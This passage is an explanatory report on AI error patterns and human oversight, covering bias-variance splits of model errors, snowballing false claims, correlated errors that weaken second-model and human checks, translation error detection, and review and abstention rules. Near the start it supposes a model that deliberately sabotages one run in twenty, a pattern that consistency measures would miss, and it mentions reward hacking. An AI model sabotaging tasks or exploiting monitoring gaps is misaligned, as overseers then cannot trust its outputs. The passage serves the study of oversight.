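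Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the runs differ less from each other.

Combining several runs (ensembling) reduces the variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias didn't change. In the arithmetic example, averaging four runs would reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and leave bias² at 0.16. A majority vote could also remove the bias, because it turns a 60% preference for the right answer into a definite choice, but neither method would help with the band.

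Ensembling works only if the operator can compare the runs before the agent acts. Averaging several attempts afterwards can't undo an email the agent has sent or a file it has deleted.

### From inconsistent errors to future failures

Hägele and colleagues infer that when more capable AI systems fail at long, difficult tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended is less likely. They therefore think research on badly specified goals, and on models that exploit flaws in their training rewards, becomes relatively more important. They reason that a more capable model may follow its training objective more closely and with less variance, so most of the remaining error could come from mistakes in the objective itself.

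The inference goes well beyond the measurements. Suppose a model sabotaged one run in twenty, chosen at random, and did the rest perfectly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, its error-incoherence would be 95%, even though every failure was deliberate. Conversely, the score in the software tasks records only which tests the code passes, so an agent that failed the same test in ten unrelated ways would count as perfectly consistent.

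The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that badly specified rewards did not meaningfully affect them. The open-ended safety questions had no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers could report only how much the answers varied. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model with an unwanted goal would pursue it consistently.

The measurements are still useful to an overseer. If errors on long tasks often appear in only some runs, one successful test run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing ten test runs in a row.

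### Unsupported claims that lead to more

Errors can also depend on each other within a single run. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checks the factual claims in long answers from 11 models in three families, and argues that unsupported claims snowball faster in larger models. The table shows the results for four Qwen3 models on one of the three question sets. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

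| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

In this table, bigger models make fewer unsupported claims at both the start and the end, although Chakrabarti concludes that they are less reliable. Their relative increase is larger partly because they start from a lower rate. On another set of questions, 97% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its rate could hardly have risen.

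The results for consecutive claims are better evidence of snowballing. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim had a 29% chance of being unsupported if the claim before it was supported, and about a 50% chance if it wasn't. In the smallest model, the chances were 74% and about 80%. The effect remained when Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for topic difficulty. A reviewer who finds one unsupported claim therefore has a reason to check the next few, which wouldn't be true if every token had the same independent chance of error, as the simple compounding argument assumes.

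Chakrabarti also splits error into bias and variance, but the variance isn't between runs. At each point in an answer, the study compares the probabilities that the model and a stronger model give to each candidate for the next token. If d is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, then

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The averages are over candidate tokens, weighted by the first model's probabilities. A high variance means that the two models disagree much more about some candidates than about others, not that the first model would give different answers if someone ran it again. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, both parts of this error shrank, but the variance's share rose from 31% to 49%. This result measures something different from the one by Hägele and colleagues, though the two may sound similar.

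The study tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its warning signal was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. The signal was therefore weaker for most of the errors, since there were 10,900 follow-on claims across four models and 2,858 first ones.

This probably happens because the first false claim is already in the text and new samples build on it. If an answer gives a scientist the wrong birthplace, every continuation may put the scientist's school in the same wrong town. An operator might do better to generate whole answers separately and compare them, because another run could give a different birthplace.

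### When the second model makes the same mistake

A different model may not repeat the first one's consistent errors, but the two may share some of them. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each gets ten wrong, and the operator sends every disagreement to a reviewer. The errors are independent in the first case below, while the models share six errors in the second. For simplicity, the models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

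| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 1 | 6 |
| First model's errors exposed by disagreement | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Questions sent to the reviewer | 18 | 8 |
| First model's error rate on the other questions | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The second model is 90% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how useful it is as a checker. When the two models share errors, the reviewer has less to do, but more than half of the first model's errors go undetected. The operator needs to know how often the second model is right when the first is wrong.

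There is evidence that stronger models make more similar errors. Hägele and colleagues cite two 2025 papers for this, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Goel, Strüber and colleagues titled *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If the trend holds, agreement between two leading models will become weaker evidence that their shared answer is right, even as both become more accurate.

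The three speech recognizers that Borodin and colleagues tested each missed about a third of the very rare words in audiobooks. All three missed the same word in 21.6% of cases, compared with only about 3% if their errors had been independent. When OWSM missed a very rare word, at least one of the other two systems got it right only about 34% of the time, compared with 54% across all words, so they helped least with the class of words that most needed checking.

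In the MIT lecture on animal behaviour, comparing Whisper with Canary would have exposed the misspelling of "Seitz" but not the error in "Lorenz", which both models transcribed as "lawrence". People can also make the same errors as a machine, so replacing the second model with a person doesn't guarantee an independent check.

### How well automatic systems locate translation errors

A second model can also mark the errors in a text, which would save reviewers a lot of time if the marks were in the right places. WMT tested whether they were in 2025 by comparing systems' marks with those of human annotators on translations from its main competition.

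Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared the marks character by character. Precision is the share of the system's marked characters that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the system found. A character with the right mark but the wrong severity earns half credit. The F1 score combines the two:

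F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The main submissions from the three teams had average F1 scores of 9.1%, 11.6% and 13.5%. The best of them, GemSpanEval, had a precision of 28% and a recall of 11%. A second human annotator scored 47.5% against the first.

That human average depends heavily on a few languages. The second annotator's F1 was 93% for Maasai, where annotators often marked whole passages as wrong, frequently because a system had made up the text. Some translations into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian were in the wrong language, dialect or script, which also made the errors easy to locate. Without those four languages, the human average falls to about 27% and the best system's average to about 11%. For translations from English into Chinese and Japanese, the second annotator scored only about 12%. People still did better on average, but much of the low agreement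 arises because it is hard to decide exactly which characters are wrong.

Looser matching gives higher figures. *In the Blind* (2026) examined 542 WMT25 documents in which people had marked at least one error. It reports that the automatic metric xCOMET found 45.8% of the human-marked errors, but that only 19.8% of its own marks fell on one. A reviewer who followed xCOMET's marks would spend most of the time on text that the annotators had accepted. In all seven language pairs, xCOMET also marked fewer minor errors where people had marked more errors, so its count of minor errors is a poor guide to which documents need review.

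An automatic checker's measured catch rate also depends on who marked the errors it is tested against. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), xCOMET and a GPT-4o-based system found 81% to 85% of the errors marked by WMT's annotators, but only 33% to 44% of those marked by highly skilled translators. WMT's annotators had found 21% of the errors the skilled translators marked. An operator who tests a checker against hurried or less skilled annotators will therefore overestimate its catch rate.

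Newer language models do much better. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three expert linguists mark errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations. They counted a match when two marked passages overlapped. The table shows agreement with the experts, including how well one expert agreed with the other two.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on severe errors |
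|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 45.5% | 65.3% |
| WMT annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| xCOMET | 36.4% | 18.3% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4, one call | 46.2% | 51.5% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
| Three different models combined | 45.8% | 60.3% | 52.1% | 82.0% |

These scores aren't comparable with the 9% to 13% from WMT25, because the annotators and some of the texts were different and the rule for matches was looser here. xCOMET, for example, scored 11.5% on English–Russian there and 24.3% here. Within the table, GPT-5.4 agreed with an expert slightly better than another expert did. It was given a detailed prompt and examples that several experts had annotated together. The same model scored 31.3% with an older, simpler prompt, so the prompt and examples matter a great deal.

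Popov and colleagues found that combining three different models raised recall by almost nine points with hardly any loss of precision, and that this worked better than calling one model several times. This suggests that the models do not all miss the same errors, so a second model can be a useful check. More than half of the combined system's marks were still in places where the expert had marked nothing, though some of those may be real errors that the expert missed.

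An overall score can hide large differences between error classes. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared four language models with human annotators on older English–German and Chinese–English translations. In the scores below, a model's error mark counted as a match only if it overlapped an annotator's mark and had the same category or severity.

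| Error class | F1 between people | F1 between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 45% | 31–43% |
| Minor errors | 33% | 12–17% |
| Mistranslation | 37% | 32–37% |
| Omission | 36% | 6–30% |
| Punctuation | 28% | 2–6% |
| Untranslated text | 12% | 0% |

The models were nearly as good as a second person at finding mistranslations, but three of the four were much worse at finding omissions. An operator could use such a model to look for mistranslations and have a person check the translation against the source for missing content. At least 80% of the character positions the models reported didn't match the words they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues had to search for those words in the text. A review tool would need to do the same to put its highlights in the right places.

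WMT (2026) changed the scoring for its next round to pair each error a system marks with at most one human-marked error, give partial credit for partial overlap and count a major error four times as much as a minor one. It also added a task in which systems identify passages with no errors. An operator needs to know which passages these are before letting any skip review. The task may be very difficult, since in the study by Almaghout and colleagues, the F1 score for identifying error-free passages was 10% between people and at most 15% between a model and people.

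A score for each translated passage may be enough to decide what to review first, even if the system can't locate the errors exactly. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces WMT26 results for this scoring task, which measure how closely differences between automatic scores correlate with differences between human scores, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best official entry, reached 0.74 without a human reference translation. COMETKiwi, an older metric that also needs no reference, reached 0.43. An operator who still uses COMETKiwi to choose passages for review could therefore probably choose better by switching to a current language model.

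## What human reviewers catch and miss

A type of error can be common and harmful but still be a poor target for human review, because reviewers may not be able to see it. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 hospital discharge letters. It leaves an important diagnosis out of 40 letters and gives an impossibly high drug dose in ten others, and each error does the same harm. A doctor who reads only the letters might notice 80% of the bad doses but just 5% of the missing diagnoses, since a letter can read well even when a diagnosis is missing. The doctor would then catch eight of the ten bad doses but only two of the 40 missing diagnoses.

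Telling the doctor to watch for omissions wouldn't help much. To find them, the doctor has to check the letter against the patient's record, which takes longer.

### What translation annotators miss

Professional annotators miss a lot too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* shows this by comparing WMT's annotators with highly skilled translators. The researchers also tested an in-house group of native Russian speakers with good English, who weren't required to have a translation degree. This group used the same scheme as WMT (ESA), with some extra examples.

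| | WMT annotators | In-house group | Skilled translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Major errors marked per passage | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors marked per passage | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Share of the skilled translators' errors found | 21% | 52% | |

The researchers describe the missed errors only as more subtle and don't break them down by kind. But the WMT annotators must have missed major errors too, because they marked only about an eighth as many of them as the skilled translators did. The skilled translators marked unnatural wording most often (1.96 times per passage), followed by mistranslations (1.16), grammar (0.68) and omissions (0.17). The WMT annotators marked only 0.65 errors of all kinds per passage, so they almost certainly missed most of the unnatural wording and probably many of the mistranslations.

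The skilled translators left unmarked about a third of the errors that the in-house group marked, so some unmarked errors reflect disagreement about what counts as an error rather than a failure to notice it. The more skilled groups also worked more slowly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of time. Still, the in-house group used nearly the same instructions as WMT's annotators and found far more errors.

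People find it especially hard to agree on some classes of error. In the comparison by Almaghout and colleagues, the F1 score between two people was 37% for mistranslations, 19% for awkward wording and 8% for inconsistencies. A single reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against inconsistent wording, even if some of the disagreement is about the label.

People were much better than models at noticing the wrong dialect. About 60% of the WMT25 translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators consistently gave these a score of zero. Four language models gave them high scores, despite also being instructed to give zero.

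### Errors that people share with machines

A human reviewer, like a second model, is a weaker check on a machine if both tend to make the same mistakes. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, looked for this overlap when speech recognition had just caught up with a commercial transcription service. On phone calls between strangers, Microsoft's recognizer had a word error rate of 5.8% and the service had 5.9%. On calls between friends and family, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

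The most common errors were largely the same for the recognizer and the transcribers. Both often wrote "is" for "was", confused "a" with "the", and dropped short words such as "I" and "it". The main exception was that the recognizer transcribed "uh" as "uh-huh" 45 times in the family calls, compared with five times for the transcribers. People rarely confuse the two because "uh" signals that the speaker wants to keep talking, while "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue.

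Visitors to a speech technology conference also tried to tell the human transcript from the machine's. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

These similarities don't show that the people and the machine got the same words wrong, because short words are so common in conversation that they would probably top any list of errors. There is better evidence that both tended to make more errors on the same speakers. Their error rates per speaker correlated at 0.65 and 0.73 in the two sets of calls.

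Having some speakers who are harder to understand would, by itself, weaken a human check of a machine transcript only a little. Suppose a person and a machine each get 2% of words wrong for half of the speakers and 10% for the other half. In 1,000 words, the machine makes 60 errors. If their errors are otherwise independent, the person also gets about five of those 60 words wrong, compared with between three and four if all speakers were equally difficult. The check becomes much weaker if both tend to mishear the same words, as separate speech recognizers do with very rare words. A reviewer who reads the machine's draft while listening may also hear what the draft leads them to expect.

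Giving the reviewer information that the machine didn't have helps. Stolcke and Droppo describe an IBM experiment that used three transcribers and a fourth person to check their work. The human error rate on the family calls fell to 6.8%. They suggest this was partly because IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's worked on separate snippets.

### Plausible answers that people accept

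A reader can easily tell when a model hasn't answered a question, but may not notice a wrong answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied how the balance between non-answers and wrong answers changed in 32 models released from 2020 to 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and reformatting information. The study sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

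Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and often gave wrong answers instead. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. Models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. When older models avoided a question, they often just produced text that didn't answer it. They weren't being careful, but nobody would have mistaken that text for an answer.

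Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the models' responses were correct. People accepted too many wrong answers for safe use on everything except easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. For example, anyone can compare an anagram's letters with those of the proposed word. On the other tasks, people could recognize hard questions but didn't reject more of the answers to them. Most participants weren't experts, so a chemist would presumably do better on the chemistry questions.

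In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were selected, they can't show how often the problems occur. Some leading models of late 2026 seldom guess, so the loss of avoidance was not inevitable. A model that guesses less gives fewer wrong answers, but people still have to recognize the ones that remain.

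Recent tests suggest that human reviewers still find it difficult to catch AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether it was right (17% of cases) or wrong (21%), so the AI's ratings can't have done much to help or harm their accuracy.

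*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) evaluated several language models over three rounds and likewise concluded that whether people notice an error depends partly on their assumptions and mental shortcuts. Its prompts covered a limited domain.

### Suggested errors and second passes

Annotators spend much of their time scanning for errors, so an AI model might help by marking likely ones in advance. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* by giving professional translators error marks suggested by GPT-4, which they could delete, change or add to. With this help, the average number of marked errors per passage rose from 0.5 to 1.6, while the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

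Some of the extra marks may be false alarms that nobody removed, since the AI alone had suggested 1.5 errors per passage and the researchers had chosen a system that tends to mark too much. The increase therefore doesn't mean that people found three times as many real errors.

Zouhar and colleagues also report that skipping the passages in which the AI finds no errors could save up to 24% of the annotation budget. The AI's suggestions themselves do not produce this saving. Skipping these passages hardly affects a comparison of translation systems, since only one pair of systems changed places. It matters more to someone who plans to publish the translations, because the translators had marked at least one error in about 12% of these passages, or about 3% of all passages. They may have missed other errors there because the AI had marked none.

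A second human review also finds errors that the first missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise existing annotations of German and English news translations. The table shows how many marks they deleted and added, as percentages of the original number. The ranges cover the two language pairs.

| Whose marks the translator revised | Deleted | Added |
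|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system's | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Annotators who revised their own work added about a third more marks. Agreement with other translators also rose after a second pass, so most of the additions were probably not arbitrary. A second person added more marks than the original annotator did, which is a reason to use a different person if the budget allows only one more pass.

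Starting from automatic marks also improved agreement and took 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing. These translators had found 2.7 times as many errors on their own as the automatic systems did. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the AI marked over three times as many errors as people working alone. The two studies used different texts and instructions, but suggestions probably add most where people would otherwise search quickly.

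Models can also point out possible errors to reviewers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. It notes that the tasks were fairly simple, and that most later experiments of this kind have tested only whether people reach the right verdict. A reviewer in one of these experiments might reject a wrong diagnosis because of a harmless detail and never notice the mistake that led to it. This would count as a success, even though the reviewer's correction wouldn't fix the problem.

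To allow a stricter test, Recchia and colleagues assembled five sets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. For each answer, experts either confirmed that it was right or marked exactly where it went wrong. An overseer can use these labels to measure whether reviewers find the actual flaw and to compare how often they catch each kind.

### Relying too much on suggestions

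People who receive AI suggestions may accept false ones, or stop looking for errors that the AI hasn't marked. Riley and colleagues tested for the first problem in one document per language pair by adding false major-error marks to words that no annotator had objected to. The translators removed most of these marks but left 13% unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The English–German average was raised by one translator who kept 79%, and the median was 13.5%.

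Zouhar and colleagues garbled some translations, for example by inserting "squirrels are never" into a sentence about a meeting, and made sure that the AI had not marked those words. Translators marked the garbled words in 71% of cases when they had AI suggestions for other parts of the text, and in 56% when they had no suggestions. So the suggestions don't seem to have stopped them from checking the rest of the text.

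A less encouraging result from the same test is that the translators scored the garbled version below the original in 76% of cases with suggestions, compared with 86% without. Ordinary mistranslations are also much harder to spot than this garbled text. But the translators showed no sign of becoming more careless as they went on, since they edited as many suggestions at the end as at the beginning. They also accepted fewer suggestions just after seeing a garbled passage that the AI had missed (73%, compared with 84% just before).

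Suggestions can also pass a model's biases on to reviewers. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions and was also used in one of the translation systems being evaluated. That system came first both in GPT-4's ranking and in the ranking by people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Zouhar and colleagues recognize this as a likely bias and propose taking suggestions from two models.

An operator who wants to use suggestions can test each reviewer both by putting false marks on correct text and by leaving real errors unmarked. The planted errors should resemble the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

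### Teaching people where a model fails

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time, but the survey can't show how well they check. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance on checking results.

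More specific warnings might help people decide when to check. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of the questions GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, but this did not make them more accurate when answering exam questions with the model's help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined each step of this process to find out why.

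Researchers first checked whether the models' errors followed patterns that people could be taught, using 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill they require. A skill counted as a failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. A lower threshold would cover more errors, but people would then distrust more correct answers.

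The next step was to test whether automatic methods could find the known patterns. An AI judge rated the descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 4 usually had enough detail to be useful for teaching. The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Its descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. Mozannar and colleagues' method, which groups similar questions first, never scored above 3.3, so the people in their experiment may have learned poor descriptions.

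Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching experiment with the same descriptions but a different measure of success. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, both before and after the teaching. Eighteen became better at predicting when the AI would fail. Everyone received the teaching and saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

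Better predictions of the model's errors don't always lead to better answers. Someone who knows that the model is unreliable on a statistics question may still use its answer if they can't solve the problem themselves. That could explain why accuracy did not improve in the earlier experiment. The warning is more useful to a reviewer who can pass the question to a statistician.

Teaching also made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. If a program can recognize the cases that a warning covers, such as passages full of rare terms, it could show the warning only there. Reviewers then wouldn't have to remember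 the pattern or judge whether it applies.

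## Deciding where to review, monitor or abstain

An operator can decide in advance which outputs people will check, so that reviewers don't have to judge each time whether a warning applies. The operator first sorts outputs into kinds that a program can recognize before anyone knows whether they are wrong, such as passages with rare terms or documents over a certain length. The operator then compares how often each kind is wrong, how much harm the errors do, how often reviewers catch them and how much work a review takes.

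### The review rule

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, c the cost of an error that nobody stops, k the catch rate and r the cost of one review. If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is p × c. If somebody does, the operator pays r and the reviewer still misses a fraction 1 − k of the errors, so the expected loss is

r + p × (1 − k) × c

This is less than p × c when

p × c × k > r

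An output is worth reviewing when the probability of an error, times the cost of the error, times the share of errors that reviewers find and fix, exceeds the cost of the review. If an output has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error costs $50 and reviewers find and fix 90% of errors, a review saves $4.50 on average, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do by changing correct outputs, which matters most where errors are rare. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are wrong, each error costs $10, and reviewers fix 80% of the errors. This saves an average of 4 cents per review. If reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of correct outputs, also at $10 each, they add about 10 cents in losses per review. Reviewing these outputs would then lose money even if the reviews were free.

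### A worked example

In this invented example, a translation service produces 10,000 outputs a week and has enough staff for 900 reviews, which all take the same time.

| Kind of output | Number | Wrong | Cost of an error | Catch rate | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 9,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Rare terms | 800 | 10% | 50 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Long documents | 200 | 15% | 100 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

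If the operator can do only a fixed number of reviews, they should first review the outputs where a review prevents the most harm. Here, they would review all 800 outputs with rare terms, then 100 of the long documents.

| How the operator chooses | Outputs reviewed | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Most harm prevented per review | 800 rare terms, 100 long documents | 3,900 |
| Highest error rate | 200 long documents, 700 rare terms | 3,750 |
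| At random | Mostly ordinary text | about 410 |

Most of the gain comes from knowing which outputs are risky. Taking the catch rate into account adds only 4% here, though it would add more with more long documents.

Without any review, the expected harm would be 7,450 units. The best plan leaves 3,550, including 2,700 in long documents, because reviewers miss four out of five errors there. Improving how reviewers check long documents could therefore prevent more harm than improving the order of review. If the operator gave reviewers a list of each document's main conditions and every translation of each term, and the catch rate rose from 0.2 to 0.5, reviewing a long document would prevent 7.5 units of harm, so long documents should come first. Reviewing all 200 of them and 700 outputs with rare terms would then prevent 4,650 units.

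If the new check takes no longer than the old one, long documents move ahead of rare terms once their catch rate passes 0.3. If it takes twice as long, it prevents 3.75 units of harm in the time of one ordinary review, and rare terms stay first. The operator should still use the new check on long documents in the time left over, because 50 careful reviews prevent 375 units of harm, while 100 quick ones in the same time prevent 300.

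Real figures would be less certain than these. If the 15% error rate came from six errors in a sample of 40 long documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The harm prevented per review would then be between 1.4 and 5.8, so the operator couldn't be sure whether to review long documents or rare terms first. The operator could still safely leave ordinary text until last, because its error rate would have to rise from 0.5% to 37.5% before reviewing it prevented as much harm as reviewing a long document.

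Operators need to measure the catch rate separately. WMT's organisers have planted errors in their annotators' material to check whether the annotators were paying attention, and *REBEAL* (2026) removes these items before counting the real translation errors. An operator who plants errors should also remove them before counting, or the error rate will be too high.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

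Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when to reject an input instead of classifying it. This is a simpler version of the review rule. The system rejects an input when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from rejecting, or p × c > r in the notation above.

That is the review rule with a catch rate of 1. It fits a case where rejecting has a known, fixed cost, for example because a person will then certainly find the right answer. When reviewers miss errors, the threshold has to be higher:

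p > r ÷ (c × k)

If a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 100, Chow's rule sends an output to a person when its chance of being wrong is above 1%. If reviewers catch 20% of errors, a review is worthwhile only when that chance is above 5%.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the number of rejections changes with the threshold. Suppose an operator raises the threshold from a 10% chance of error to 11%, and the system accepts 100 more outputs. Each has a chance of error between 10% and 11%, so this adds about 10 or 11 errors. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors without anyone checking an answer, but only if the system's probabilities are right.

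A model's probabilities are often wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds for different kinds of output may also help. If a model reports 95% confidence in everything but is right 99% of the time on ordinary text and 85% on long documents, no single confidence threshold can separate the two kinds of text.

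Selective classification is the modern name for predicting only on some inputs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, describe it with two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which is simply the error rate if every error counts the same. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at each level of coverage, starting with the safest outputs. The translation service would have these points on its curve:

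| Outputs released without review | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary text and rare terms | 98% | 1.3% |
| Everything | 100% | 1.55% |

An operator can choose a point on the curve by assigning a penalty to each rejection, by setting a maximum risk and accepting as many inputs as possible, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the inputs by expected loss and accept those below a threshold. This helps an operator who can't say what the penalty should be but knows what error rate customers will tolerate.

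If the translation service sets a maximum of 1%, it can release all the ordinary text and 500 of the 800 outputs with rare terms, for 95% coverage. The service can't tell the 800 apart, so it has to pick the 500 at random. The proof covers this case with a rule that accepts inputs exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability, which is 62.5% here.

Someone who follows the risk-coverage curve would hold back long documents first, because they are the riskiest, but the review rule puts rare terms first. They differ because selective risk covers only the outputs that the system releases, not what happens to the rest. The curve is therefore a good guide to abstention, but a poor guide to review when reviewers catch some kinds of error much better than others.

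It also matters whether a promised error rate covers all questions or only those the system answers. In the trivia experiment by Terven and colleagues, the trained selector answered less than a third of the questions. It gave wrong answers to only 4.5% of all questions, but 14.5% of the answers it gave were wrong (its selective risk). Some methods guarantee a limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly, assuming new questions resemble the old ones. A 5% limit of that kind would sound reassuring, even though about one in seven of the answers users saw in this experiment was wrong.

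### Predicting difficulty from the source text

To rank outputs, the operator needs some sign of which ones are likely to be wrong. Some signs are available before the model runs, so the operator can send a difficult text straight to a human translator or a stronger model without paying for a translation that nobody will use.

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti et al., 2025) compared several ways of predicting from the source text how well a system would translate it. The best method, Sentinel-src, is a language model trained on past human ratings of translations, but it reads only the source. Kocmi and colleagues used a later version to choose hard documents for WMT25.

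The test used texts from the 2024 competition. For each translation system, the researchers used Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) to compare the predicted ranking of the texts with their ranking by human scores. They then averaged the results over systems and languages.

| Method | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Word rarity | −0.04 |
| Height of the sentence's grammatical tree | 0.08 |
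| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.08 |
| Text length | 0.12 |
| Four models translate the text and a metric scores the results | 0.18 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.18 |
| Best possible from the source text alone | 0.22 |

Sentinel-src came close to the best possible score, but that score is low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.18 means it orders about 59 of 100 pairs of texts correctly, compared with 50 for guessing. It wouldn't be safe to release a translation without review just because its source text looked easy. The prediction is better suited to picking hard texts from a large collection. When Proietti and colleagues used it to select difficult subsets, human scores dropped nearly as much as with a perfect selection, whereas choosing the longest texts was hardly better than choosing at random.

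The limit is so low partly because different systems do badly on different texts. The human scores for any two of four leading systems correlated at only 0.15 to 0.22, and those for a system and a human translator correlated at 0.11 to 0.14. Noise in the human scores probably explains some of that weakness. Knowing the target language would raise the limit to 0.30.

Differences in method and texts may explain why the result for word rarity seems to contradict the strong link between rare terms and bad translations of Galen. Proietti and colleagues averaged the frequency of all the words in a text, so common words like "the" dominate the result, whereas the Galen study counted the share of words that were rare. The 2024 texts were also mostly general rather than technical. Texts made up of common words can still be hard to translate. Sentinel-src rated the single word "Washington" as easy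 and "City get a nice easy draw at home" as hard, because the second text has headline-style grammar and "City" is a football club. The share of rare terms is worth using in a specialised field where a local sample confirms that it works, but probably not as a general measure of difficulty.

### Detecting error-free translations

After the model has run, a checking system can examine the translation itself. In a new task at WMT26 (2026), systems look for error-free passages, which are meant to be publishable without further human work. A passage counts as error-free if a human annotator marked no errors and scored it at least 85 out of 100. Systems can't use a human reference translation, since an operator wouldn't have one.

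The organisers chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the main measure. Let TP be the number of error-free passages that the system passes, FP the passages with errors that it passes, TN the passages with errors that it holds back and FN the error-free passages that it holds back. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

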